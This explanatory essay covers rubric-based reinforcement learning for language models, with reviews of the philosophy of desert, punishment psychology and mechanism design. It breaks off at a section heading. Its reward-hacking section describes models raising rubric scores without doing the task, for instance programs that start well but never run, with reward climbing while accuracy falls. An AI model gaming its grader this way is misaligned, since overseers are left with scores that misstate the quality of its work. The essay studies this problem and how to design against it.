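# Deserved credit and incentives in the grading of AI outputs

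## How grades are used to train AI models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, grade very large numbers of the models' answers. They use some grades only to measure how good a model is, and others to train it. Training on grades makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well and less likely to give answers like those that scored badly.

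Giving partial credit for failed work, as a teacher might, can have an unwelcome effect in training. Suppose a model makes four attempts at writing a program that finds duplicate invoices, and all four fail. One attempt loads the data correctly and breaks the problem into sensible steps before it goes wrong, so the grader gives it two points out of ten and the others zero. Two points may be a fair grade, but because the other attempts scored nothing, the update moves the model towards the one with the decent start. After thousands of such problems, the model has learned to make decent starts, but it may not have learned to finish.

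A grader can try to give an answer the score it deserves or try to make the wanted behaviour more common, and the same score may serve one aim and harm the other. When this happens depends on how the training method turns scores into changes in the model.

### From human preferences to checklists

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because mathematically it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

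In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. A developer samples two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict what people would prefer. During training, it scores answers from the model being trained, far more than anyone could read. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe RLHF as the predominant way of fitting models to human preferences. Its weakness is that a single preference label combines everything the rater cared about. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the developer cannot specify how much each quality should count, and that the reward model may pick up on incidental features such as length or formatting.

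In mathematics and programming, a program can grade outputs without relying on human taste by checking the final number or running tests. Medical advice and most writing can't be checked this way, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and describes a range from a single overall mark to "atomic" rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

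Rubrics written by experts cost the most. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, nearly ten for each conversation. The physicians worked across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and the benchmark covers seven themes and five axes of quality. Paid raters, who mostly compare answers in RLHF, can also draft or correct criteria. Wolfe describes a collection of about 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both together. The cost of human work pushes developers to have a language model write the whole list.

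### The rubric score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula for turning a checklist into a reward:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. The rubric has k criteria. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ for its importance and a result cⱼ, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when all weights are positive, so that a long rubric does not give larger rewards than a short one. If the only criterion is "the final answer is correct", the formula reduces to the automatic check that developers use in mathematics.

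One prompt in their medical data concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. His calculated deficit is 780 milliequivalents, but safe practice is to give about 150 at first. The table applies the rubric, in shortened wording, to an imaginary answer that calculates the deficit correctly and then recommends giving all 780 with no warning.

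| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula for the deficit | 5 | met |
| Recommends about 150 over the first four hours | 5 | not met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 3 | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | met |
| Notes that the deficit calls for caution | 2 | not met |
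| Pitfall: gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | committed |

The answer earns 8 of the 22 points on the six positive criteria, or 0.36. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula for rubrics that contain negative weights. An answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of the fault's weight, and the total is divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. With this formula, the answer scores 8 out of 23, or 0.35.

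In training, the right-hand column is almost always filled in by another language model, called the judge (or, in some papers, the verifier). Judges have known biases. Wolfe lists several, including a preference for longer answers and for answers the judge itself produced. Judges also differ considerably in accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it erred mostly by giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit for 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly refused it for 4.4%.

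Some of that generosity looks much like a kind teacher's willingness to reward a partly correct answer. The same researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for an answer that supplied only some of them, although the rubric was strictly yes-or-no.

### Why only differences teach

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the most common way of turning these scores into an update, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The update makes every word of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less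 likely if the advantage is negative. A further term keeps the model close to where it started.

If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their average is 0.4. The table shows what happens when a grader adds points to these scores in two different ways, leaving out the division for now.

| Grading | A | B | C | D | Average | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 |
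| 0.1 extra for every answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 |
| 0.3 extra for A's good opening | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.475 | +0.025, −0.075, −0.075, +0.125 |

Extra points given equally to every answer cancel out when the average is subtracted, so general leniency has no effect on training. Points for a behaviour that only some answers show do have an effect. If answer A gets an extra 0.3 for its opening, the update switches from discouraging only A to mildly encouraging it and discouraging B and C, whose scores have not changed. *MetaRubric* (2026) found similar reversals in real training data. It replayed recorded groups of answers and found that removing one award, given for content the answer did not contain, could flip an advantage from positive to negative.

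Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when nearly every attempt fails. If the four attempts at the invoice program score 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, then after the subtraction and the division, the attempt with the decent start has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. These numbers would be exactly the same if that attempt had been a perfect program with a score of 1, so partial credit pushes the model as hard as a complete success would when every other attempt in the group scores 0.

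*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division for the related reason that it gives extra weight to questions on which almost all answers succeed or almost all fail. Its variant of the method only subtracts the average, so the decent start gets 0.15, where a perfect program would get 0.75. The push is weaker but in the same direction. Another popular variant compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is the same as subtracting the average of the whole group and multiplying the result by a constant (four thirds, for a group of four).

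If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can happen on hard problems, where every answer may score zero, and it is one reason people who train models favor partial credit. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, recommends partial credit for that case. It can also happen when every answer earns the same credit, so a point for citing sources affects training only while some answers cite sources and others don't. Wolfe describes how DR Tulu, a system that trains models to write research reports, drops criteria during training if all answers score the same on them, and ranks the rest by how much their scores vary.

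### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write a rubric for each, working from a reference answer. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them using the rubric. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the same judge but no rubric, so the judge just gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10.

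On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model trained without a rubric scored 0.249, and the model trained on the weighted sum scored 0.298. Training did better still, at 0.319, when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark without a fixed formula. In the ICLR conference version, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a best improvement over rubric-free marking of 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

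It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the rubrics. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with a judge that had no rubric, but could compare each answer with the reference answer, scored 0.316, almost the same as the best rubric method. The rubrics drew on those same reference answers. In a separate set of runs, when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without them, the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.4%. Much of the benefit may come from the information in an expert's answer, with the rubric as a convenient way to deliver it. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which favors models trained with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues, a group that includes Gunjal, later chose GPT-4o-mini as their example of a weak judge.

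### Measuring, choosing and training

HealthBench was created to measure models, but in some side experiments Gunjal and colleagues trained on one part of it and tested on another. The same criteria and arithmetic were thus used for both training and measurement, and there is a third use between the two.

When a score is used only to measure a model, a point given out of generosity changes the reported score but not the model. Anyone who knows the grader is generous can allow for it.

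When people use a score to choose between two companies' models, or between saved versions of one model, a point matters only if it changes the ranking. In one medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. A developer choosing by that score would keep the version from step 200, and would still do so if every version had received an extra point.

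Training applies the score to every sampled answer. One pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each produces about 320,000 grades, and each grade slightly adjusts the model. Over that many repetitions, the model can pick up a grader's habit even if it is too slight to change any ranking. This kind of grading is also used outside research code. Shan and Shao report that technical papers for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all large Chinese models, describe rubric-like criteria in their training or data preparation, though often only in part.

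### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. A model that has learned to write programs that begin well but never run is hacking its reward, even if the grader awarded every point honestly.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Their definition is narrower, covering cases where optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, across all possible policies that choose their actions with some randomness, this holds only if either the stand-in or the true reward is constant, and a model learns nothing from a constant reward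 because of the subtraction described above. At least in principle, then, a model can score higher on a rubric that is good enough to learn from while doing worse at what the rubric's author wanted.

The first sign of undeserved credit is usually a gap between the reward and another measure of answer quality. Verma recounts a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for such a gap by having a stronger judge from another model family re-grade the answers every 20 training steps, and counting the criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger one rejects. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the count is an estimate.

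A second judge of this sort catches only some of the problems. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish errors by the judge, which credits criteria the answer does not meet, from important omissions in the rubric, which would lead even a perfect judge to reward the wrong answer. In their experiments, a better judge greatly reduced the false credits, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the model as it was before training.

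## What people think a grade should reward

Someone writing a rubric has to decide how many points a sound plan or a correct formula is worth, and a natural way to decide is to ask what the answer deserves. Philosophers have explained in some detail what that question means. Psychologists have tested whether people who set penalties also consider the effects of those penalties, and most people in their experiments did not.

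### A claim about the past

Joel Feinberg's "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963) gave the analysis of desert that most later writers use. Morrison (2020), in *Just deserts?*, applies it to English university degrees and quotes its formula: "S deserves X in virtue of F", where S is a person, X is a form of treatment and F is a fact about S. For example, a student (S) might deserve a high grade (X) because she wrote a good paper (F). Philosophers call F the desert base, a term Schmidtz (2008) credits to Feinberg.

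Only some facts can serve as a base. Feinberg, as quoted by Babcock, required "some possessed characteristic or prior activity" of the person, and thought that the right characteristic depends on the treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* discusses narrower conditions that others have proposed, including that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. This seems right for students and criminals, but not for diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food, who deserve compensation even though they aren't responsible for getting sick. A more widely supported condition is that the base must come first in time, which would explain why it is wrong to punish people for crimes they have not yet committed.

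Good consequences don't make a reward or punishment deserved. Suppose that hanging an innocent man would frighten others out of committing a series of cruel crimes. It would then be true of him that his punishment would do good, but he still wouldn't deserve it. Similarly, giving an answer a point may improve a model's later answers even if the answer doesn't deserve it, and a deserved point may make later answers worse.

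Schmidtz disagrees with part of this. According to Morrison's summary, he holds that a person can deserve an opportunity because of what she will do with it, which is roughly how employers hire people. Most philosophers of desert reject this idea because a performance that has not happened yet cannot support a claim made today. Some partial credit also depends on future performance. A grader who rewards a good opening because it should lead to finished programs later is making a prediction, and it can fail, as the invoice program in the previous section shows.

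### Entitlement, need and incentive

In everyday speech, "deserve" also covers claims that have nothing to do with desert in Feinberg's sense. One of these is entitlement, which comes from a rule. In Feinberg's example, the candidate who wins a majority of the electoral votes is entitled to the American presidency, but a different candidate may deserve it for being honest and intelligent and having a good programme. Similarly, the first runner to cross the line is entitled to the trophy, even though a clearly faster runner who was injured mid-race may deserve it.

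An answer that meets a rubric's criterion is entitled to the points, even if it met the criterion by luck. Morrison discusses the philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson, who says the same of examinations. A student who gets every question right is entitled to an A, but deserves it only if effort or intelligence produced the right answers. Morrison replies that examiners judge intelligence, and perhaps effort, as they mark, so entitlement and desert normally go together. The two are more likely to differ when a judge only checks whether a required statement is present. In rubric training, desert matters mainly when somebody chooses the criteria and weights, which the judge then just has to apply.

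A student who will lose a scholarship without a B needs the B, even if the essay is too poor to deserve it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes theories that treat need and desert as separate parts of justice, which people have to weigh against each other when they conflict.

Incentives are meant to influence future behavior. In *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments* (1993), the psychologist Jonathan Baron defines reward and punishment broadly enough to include "anything that affects the frequencies of certain behavior". He meant it for wages, taxes and fines, but the definition almost literally describes what a score does in reinforcement learning.

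The same payment often has more than one justification. Feinberg observed that garbage collectors earn more than other workers of similar skill because employers need to attract people to unpleasant work. He thought they might also deserve the extra money as compensation for the unpleasantness. If plenty of people volunteered at a lower wage, only the second reason would remain. Feinberg called desert "essentially a nonutilitarian concept", meaning that it does not depend on good results. He thought desert always gives a reason for treating someone in a certain way, but not always a decisive one.

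### What graders give credit for

Graders who agree that a grade should be deserved can still disagree about what makes it deserved. The table applies five common bases to the invoice program.

| Basis | What earns the points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | The finished result | The program finds the duplicates |
| Progress | Improvement on earlier work | The program fails, but gets further than the last version |
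| Effort | The work that went in | The program fails after a long and thorough attempt |
| Sound method | A good approach, whatever the result | The program takes sensible steps before it goes wrong |
| Good faith | An honest attempt at the task | The program fails, and the answer admits it |

In *A Question about Grading* (2025), Cahn accepts only the first. Cahn, a philosopher who has written several books on university teaching, was replying to a reviewer who suggested grading for intellectual progress. The reviewer imagined two students in an introductory French course: a native speaker who gets perfect scores and learns nothing, and a beginner who scores a little lower and learns a great deal. Cahn thinks the difference in progress should not affect their grades. Cahn also thinks effort should not count, though a teacher can praise it in person or in a letter of recommendation. Cahn's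 elementary school gave separate grades for mastery and effort.

Cahn's argument rests on what readers can learn from a grade. Someone who sees an A in ancient philosophy on a transcript assumes that the student did excellent work. If the A might instead stand for regular attendance or a moving story about a hard childhood, the reader learns very little from it. This is a good argument about scores that people use to measure or compare models, but it does not settle how to score answers in training, where the score has an effect even if nobody reads it. If answers are graded by achievement alone, the model also learns nothing from a problem that it fails on every attempt.

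Achievement can also be hard to assign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Michael Boylan's thought experiment about two people doing puzzles. The first receives a puzzle that is already 80% complete and finishes it. The second starts from nothing and completes 80%. Many people would credit the first, who has a finished puzzle, although the second did four times as much. A rubric author faces the same choice when one prompt supplies most of a working program and another supplies none.

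Napoletano (2021), in *Measurement and desert*, also argues that nobody deserves a grade at all. A sprinter who runs 100 metres in 10.47 seconds and comes second deserves the second-place ribbon, but it would be odd to say that she deserves to have the clock show 10.47, because the clock only records how fast she ran. On this view, a grade records a performance in the same way. The performance may make a student deserve praise or a prize, and the grade is evidence for it.

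An obvious objection to Napoletano's view is that people do say a figure skater deserved a higher score. Napoletano answers with the example of a race timed by hand. A timekeeper who gets the time wrong has failed in a professional duty to measure accurately, and the runner can complain of that without claiming to deserve a particular time. This seems right for a benchmark, where a point given out of generosity is simply a measurement error. A training score is harder to fit into the argument because it is both a measurement and a reward. Napoletano grants that grades can motivate students but does not regard this as essential to them, whereas the whole purpose of a training score is to change the model.

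Ordinary grades also serve several purposes. The share of English students who received a first-class degree rose from 16% in 2010–11 to 27% in 2016–17, and the regulator, the Office for Students, worried that universities might be lowering their standards. Morrison attributes this worry to the regulator's duty to keep degrees informative for employers. He argues that informing employers and similar uses should be secondary, because a fair grade must be based on the student's past work.

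### Fines that could deter nobody

If people set rewards and penalties for their effects, the amounts should change when the effects change. Baron and Ilana Ritov tested this in 1993 with a questionnaire about injuries from medical products. They asked respondents to imagine a law under which one panel sets the company's fine and another sets the victim's compensation. The fine goes to the government, which also pays the compensation, and neither panel knows the other's decision. Respondents therefore had no reason to raise a fine to help a victim.

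According to Baron's chapter, the 93 respondents were arbitrators (mostly retired judges), environmental activists, members of the American Economic Association, undergraduates and a few law students. They considered two cases. In one, a woman becomes sterile after taking a new but well-tested contraceptive pill. In the other, a vaccine kills a child, although going without it would have been much riskier.

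The first test compared two versions of the same injury. In one version, a company that stopped selling the product would replace it with a safer one, so a fine might do some good. In the other, the company would stop making such products, so a fine might deprive people of something useful. The second test described a secret fine that a long-term insurance policy would cover at fixed rates. Respondents were told that this fine could not affect what any company did in future. The table shows how many people would have fined the company in at least one case.

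| Change in the effect of the fine | People | Lowered it | Raised it | Left it the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would remove a useful product | 74 | 23 | 3 | 48 |
| It could deter nobody | 72 | 17 | 7 | 48 |

About two thirds did not respond to the incentive in either test, even though lowering the fine in just one of the two medical cases counted as a response. In the first test, most people who lowered the fine mentioned incentives when explaining their answers, but only one of the others did. Baron concludes that most respondents did not notice the issue. The professional groups gave broadly similar answers, so a career in law or economics seems to have made little difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

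Respondents also gave weight to the past when they set compensation. Only the victim's need should have mattered, and it was the same whatever had caused the injury. Yet 58% of 69 respondents gave less in at least one case when the injury was caused by nature rather than a company, and none gave more. Baron then asked 32 students to distribute a dead millionaire's money to injured people who would never learn the cause of their injuries. Half of the students paid the same whatever the cause, and 15 of the other 16 usually paid more when someone's carelessness was to blame.

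### Stated aims and actual sentences

*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) examined the same question for crime in three studies with Princeton University students. The researchers changed details of a crime and observed which changes affected the sentence the students gave. They did not rely on asking people for their reasons, because people tend to agree with every respectable reason for punishment they hear.

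If punishment should be deserved, it should depend on how serious the harm was and whether the offender had a sympathetic motive. If the aim is instead to deter crime, a crime that police rarely detect needs a heavier penalty, because offenders weigh the penalty by their chance of getting caught. A widely publicized crime also needs a heavier penalty, because more people will learn from the punishment. In a preliminary check, 117 students sorted these details under the two theories and agreed with the researchers 72% of the time.

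In the first study, 336 students read about an embezzler or a company polluter and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7.

| | Less deserving of punishment | More deserving of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Less reason to deter | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| More reason to deter | 4.17 | 5.46 |

Moving across the table adds about 1.3 points, the difference between several months in jail and just over a year. Moving down it adds about 0.1, too little to distinguish from chance. A statistical analysis traced the effect of desert to how serious the crime seemed and how much moral outrage the students felt.

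The second study, with 329 students, checked whether students had overlooked the details about deterrence. It made the contrasts stronger and asked about them directly. The students had noticed which crimes were hard to detect and which would receive publicity, but this had no effect on their sentences. Afterwards, 96 of them set the sentence again, once by desert and once by deterrence. Their average was 3.7 for desert and 4.8 for deterrence, compared with 3.8 when they followed their own judgment. They seemed to take deterrence to mean harsher punishment in general, since they raised the sentence whether or not the crime was hard to detect.

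The third study compared what people say they want with what they do. Its 351 students read about an embezzlement at a company that had not yet found the culprit. On a scale from 1 to 7, they favoured spending more on preventing such crimes (5.5) than on catching this offender (4.2). After learning of an arrest, they set a sentence, which again depended on the offender's motive and not on how hard the crime was to detect. How much they favoured spending on prevention also depended on the motive. The "strongly stated preferences for deterrence theory" described in the paper's abstract appear only in the answers about spending. When asked directly how far they supported each theory, the students rated both above the midpoint, with desert slightly ahead of deterrence (5.4 to 4.7). They moderately supported deterrence but took no account of it when setting sentences.

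Deterrence could explain why polluters got heavier sentences than embezzlers, since society gains more from preventing worse crimes, but it does not explain the third study, where the crime was always embezzlement and only the motive varied. The money went either to underpaid factory workers or to a gambling account. In a further test, Carlsmith and colleagues told 138 students that a crime had become more harmful, or more common, over ten years. Many raised the sentence when the harm had increased, but greater frequency had no significant effect.

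These were students responding to imaginary crimes. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade separately reached a similar result with personal injury cases. They varied only the probability that a wrongdoer would be caught, and found no effect on the punitive damages people awarded.

Carlsmith and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that people may reason about deterrence when they set a general policy and about desert when they judge a particular offender. If so, rubric authors, who write rules, might take better account of incentives than raters, who score single answers. But when Sunstein and colleagues asked about policies directly in their second study, substantial majorities rejected raising penalties where detection is unlikely and lowering them where it is likely. Rubric authors also do not always set general policy. The physicians who wrote the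 HealthBench criteria, for example, wrote them for individual conversations.

### From crimes to AI outputs

All of these experiments are about punishment and compensation. None of the participants graded an AI output or wrote a rubric, so applying the results to people who do is an inference.

There are reasons to doubt this inference. Feinberg himself put grades and punishments in different categories. Punishment and reward separate people who deserve ill from people who deserve good, while grades and prizes only separate those who deserve something from those who don't. In the crime studies, moral outrage accounted for much of the effect, and few people feel outraged when a program misses a duplicate invoice. The inference looks safest for answers that seem dishonest, because a rater may well feel something like the students' anger.

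Raters find it hard to take incentives into account even if they want to. A rater who sees one answer at a time does not know how the others in the group scored, and so cannot tell what effect a point will have, just as a juror may not know how often a crime goes undetected. The rater has only the visible quality of the answer to go on.

A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could give two groups of raters the same answers, tell one group that the scores will appear in a report and the other that they will train the model, and see whether the second group awards fewer points for good starts. They could also ask rubric authors to set weights for each purpose. In their work on rubric training, Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues study how accurately judges apply criteria and what models learn from the scores, but not what the people who choose the criteria are trying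 to achieve.

### Good rules in the wrong place

Baron explains results like these by arguing that people learn moral rules that usually work, then keep applying them when the reason for the rule is absent. Suppose an uncle can give ten lottery tickets to one nephew or one ticket to each of two nephews. Many people would feel bound to give one to each. Equal shares are a sensible rule for money, because an extra dollar does more for someone who has few. Chances of winning do not lose value in this way, and ten tickets make it more likely than two that one of the nephews will win. Baron suggests that people who apply the rule to tickets do not know what justifies it for money.

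The same account fits the fines. Punishing harmful conduct usually discourages it, so a person can follow the rule of punishing such conduct for years without thinking about deterrence, and will then apply it to a secret fine that deters nobody. Credit for sound method could be a similar rule, learned in the classroom. A student who gets half marks for a good approach usually also gets a comment on what went wrong and can use it next time, while a model gets only the score.

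It is less certain that people are making a mistake, because they may understand deterrence but care more about justice. The evidence is mixed. Carlsmith's students misapplied deterrence when they tried to use it, which suggests poor understanding, but the people in Sunstein's second study rejected the policy when they saw it spelled out. Calling the pattern a "bias", as Baron does, also assumes utilitarianism, the view that the best decision is the one with the best consequences for everyone it affects. A court can reject this view more easily than a developer scoring answers for training can, because the developer is scoring them in order to change what the model does.

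Working out the consequences of each award may not be the best way to decide it. Baron gives the example of students who ask for extra time on an assignment. A teacher who examined every request would find a few that seemed deserving but would misjudge some, and might make fewer mistakes by refusing them all. "I must accept error to avoid more error", Baron writes, paraphrasing the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Rejecting a rule therefore requires showing that another way of deciding would do better, not just that the rule sometimes gives the wrong result.

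A rubric author who tries to predict the effect of every point could easily do worse than one who follows a simple rule. Grading by desert also requires a judgment about each case, so this is a weak argument for it. The teacher in Baron's example does better by ignoring who deserves an extension. Developers also have an advantage over teachers and courts, since they can train one copy of a model with partial credit and another without it, and count how many programs each one finishes. But each comparison requires a training run, so for most of the criteria in a large collection of rubrics, developers will still depend on somebody's sense of what a good answer should earn.

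## Grading rules under which the wanted behaviour scores best

Rubric authors can check their sense of what an answer should earn against incentive compatibility, the central idea of mechanism design. This branch of economics studies how to write the rules of an auction, a tax or a vote when the people taking part know things the designer doesn't and will use them to their own advantage. The idea applies to grading with a few changes.

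### Honest reports and good answers

Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) defines a set of rules as incentive compatible if all participants do best by reporting their private information truthfully, whatever the others do.

Suppose a village is considering a bridge that costs 90, and one villager's neighbours report that it is worth a total of 70 to them. Under a scheme that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised in the early 1970s, the village builds the bridge if the reported values add up to more than the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus what everyone else reported, which is 20 for this villager. If the bridge is worth 30 to her, she gains 10 by saying so. If she says 15 in the hope of paying less, the village doesn't build it and she loses that gain. If it is worth only 15 to her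 and she says 30, she pays 20 and loses 5. Her report affects whether the village builds the bridge but not what she pays for it, so lying never helps her.

Later economists, especially Roger Myerson, extended the theory to actions that the designer cannot see, and to rules that make honesty best on average rather than in every case. Graders need both extensions because they see the answer but not the work behind it, and because the score depends partly on luck and on the judge's mistakes. A grading rule is incentive compatible if the wanted behaviour has a higher expected score (the average over many attempts) than any alternative open to whoever is being graded. In training, a tie is not enough, because answers with equal scores leave the model unchanged. Economists often accept a tie, because people who gain nothing by misbehaving may as well do what they are asked.

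A rubric author applies the test by naming the wanted behaviour, listing the alternatives and comparing their expected scores. Suppose a developer wants a model to read each source before citing it. If the model reads its sources, it has time for 10 citations, and 95% of the sources support its claims. If it cites from titles alone, it has time for 30, but only 60% of the sources support its claims.

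| Rule | 10 citations, read | 30 citations, unread |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each citation | 10 | 30 |
| One point for each citation that supports its claim | 9.5 | 18 |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The middle rule fails the test because its author did not consider longer lists. It looks strict, and it would pass if the author compared only answers of equal length. Reading scores highest under the last rule, except that an answer with a single very safe citation could score 1 and beat it.

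Graders usually want both honest reports and real work. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) includes both in its definition of an incentive-compatible rule for the classroom. Students who have done the work must do best by reporting what they learned, and the work must raise their expected grade by enough to outweigh the effort. Giving everybody full marks leaves students no reason to lie, but also no reason to work. Giving no marks for "I don't know" may reward work but still tempt students to guess.

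### Studying, cheating and copying

Unwanted behaviour can score best even when every mark measures something worthwhile. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) describes a teacher who sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. The table shows the final grade of a student who spends ten hours on one of these.

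| Weight on test and homework | Studying | Cheating | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 70% and 30% | 20 | 21 | 9 |

If the test has weight a and the homework weight b, an hour of studying is worth 2a + 2b, an hour of cheating 3a and an hour of copying 3b. Studying beats cheating when a is less than 2b and beats copying when b is less than 2a, so it scores best only if each weight is less than twice the other. At exactly twice, there is a tie. Studying wins under balanced weights because it raises both marks, although cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster.

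A teacher who thinks the test matters three times as much as the homework might reasonably give it three times the weight. These weights would reflect what each piece of work deserves, but they would also make cheating the student's best plan.

If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark, no weights work, because a would have to be more than twice b and b more than twice a. The student can replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same two marks and have 20 minutes left over. The teacher cannot prevent this with a more complicated formula, as long as better marks never lower the grade. For example, if the grade is the lower of the two marks, ten hours of studying earn a 10, while five hours of cheating and five of copying earn a 15.

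Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any monotone rule can make a certain way of spending effort score best, then some weighted sum of the marks can too. A rule is monotone if higher marks never lead to a worse result and there is always some mark worth raising. A rubric that only adds up points is therefore no weaker in this respect than one with elaborate conditions.

The theorem assumes that the student has a fixed amount of effort and finds the best way to use it. It also assumes that effort turns into marks with certainty, at a constant or diminishing rate, and that no action lowers a mark, so the model leaves out cheating that damages a student's record. To find the right weights, the teacher must know how much each action adds to each mark.

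When no weights work, the teacher has to measure something else. Suppose the teacher adds an oral exam, where an hour of studying adds 1 point and cheating and copying add nothing. If the test counts for 20%, the homework for 20% and the oral exam for 60%, an hour of studying adds 1 point to the overall grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 0.6.

### Work that nobody measures

Often there is no equivalent of the oral exam. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance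 rating.

In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and spending more on one can make the other more burdensome. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for each extra unit of measured work is

bonus = V₁ − d × V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If both kinds of work are worth 1 and d is 0.6, the bonus should be 0.4. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach writing, d is negative and the bonus should be more than 1. When measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

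Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail, that the builder can shift effort freely between speed and detail, and that builders do some work willingly for a fixed fee. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort away from detail, so the homeowner does best to pay only the fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although they mention frequent design changes as another possible reason.

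In rubric training, the unmeasured work is whatever the criteria leave out. A fixed fee corresponds to giving every answer the same score, which teaches the model nothing, so in practice it means leaving some kinds of prompt out of reinforcement learning and relying on what the model learned earlier. A small bonus corresponds to shorter training, or to a stronger pull back towards the starting model.

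Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A developer could similarly use reinforcement learning for problems with an automatic check and train creative writing in some other way. The split would be less complete than between two people, because both kinds of training change the same network.

### Getting peer graders to read

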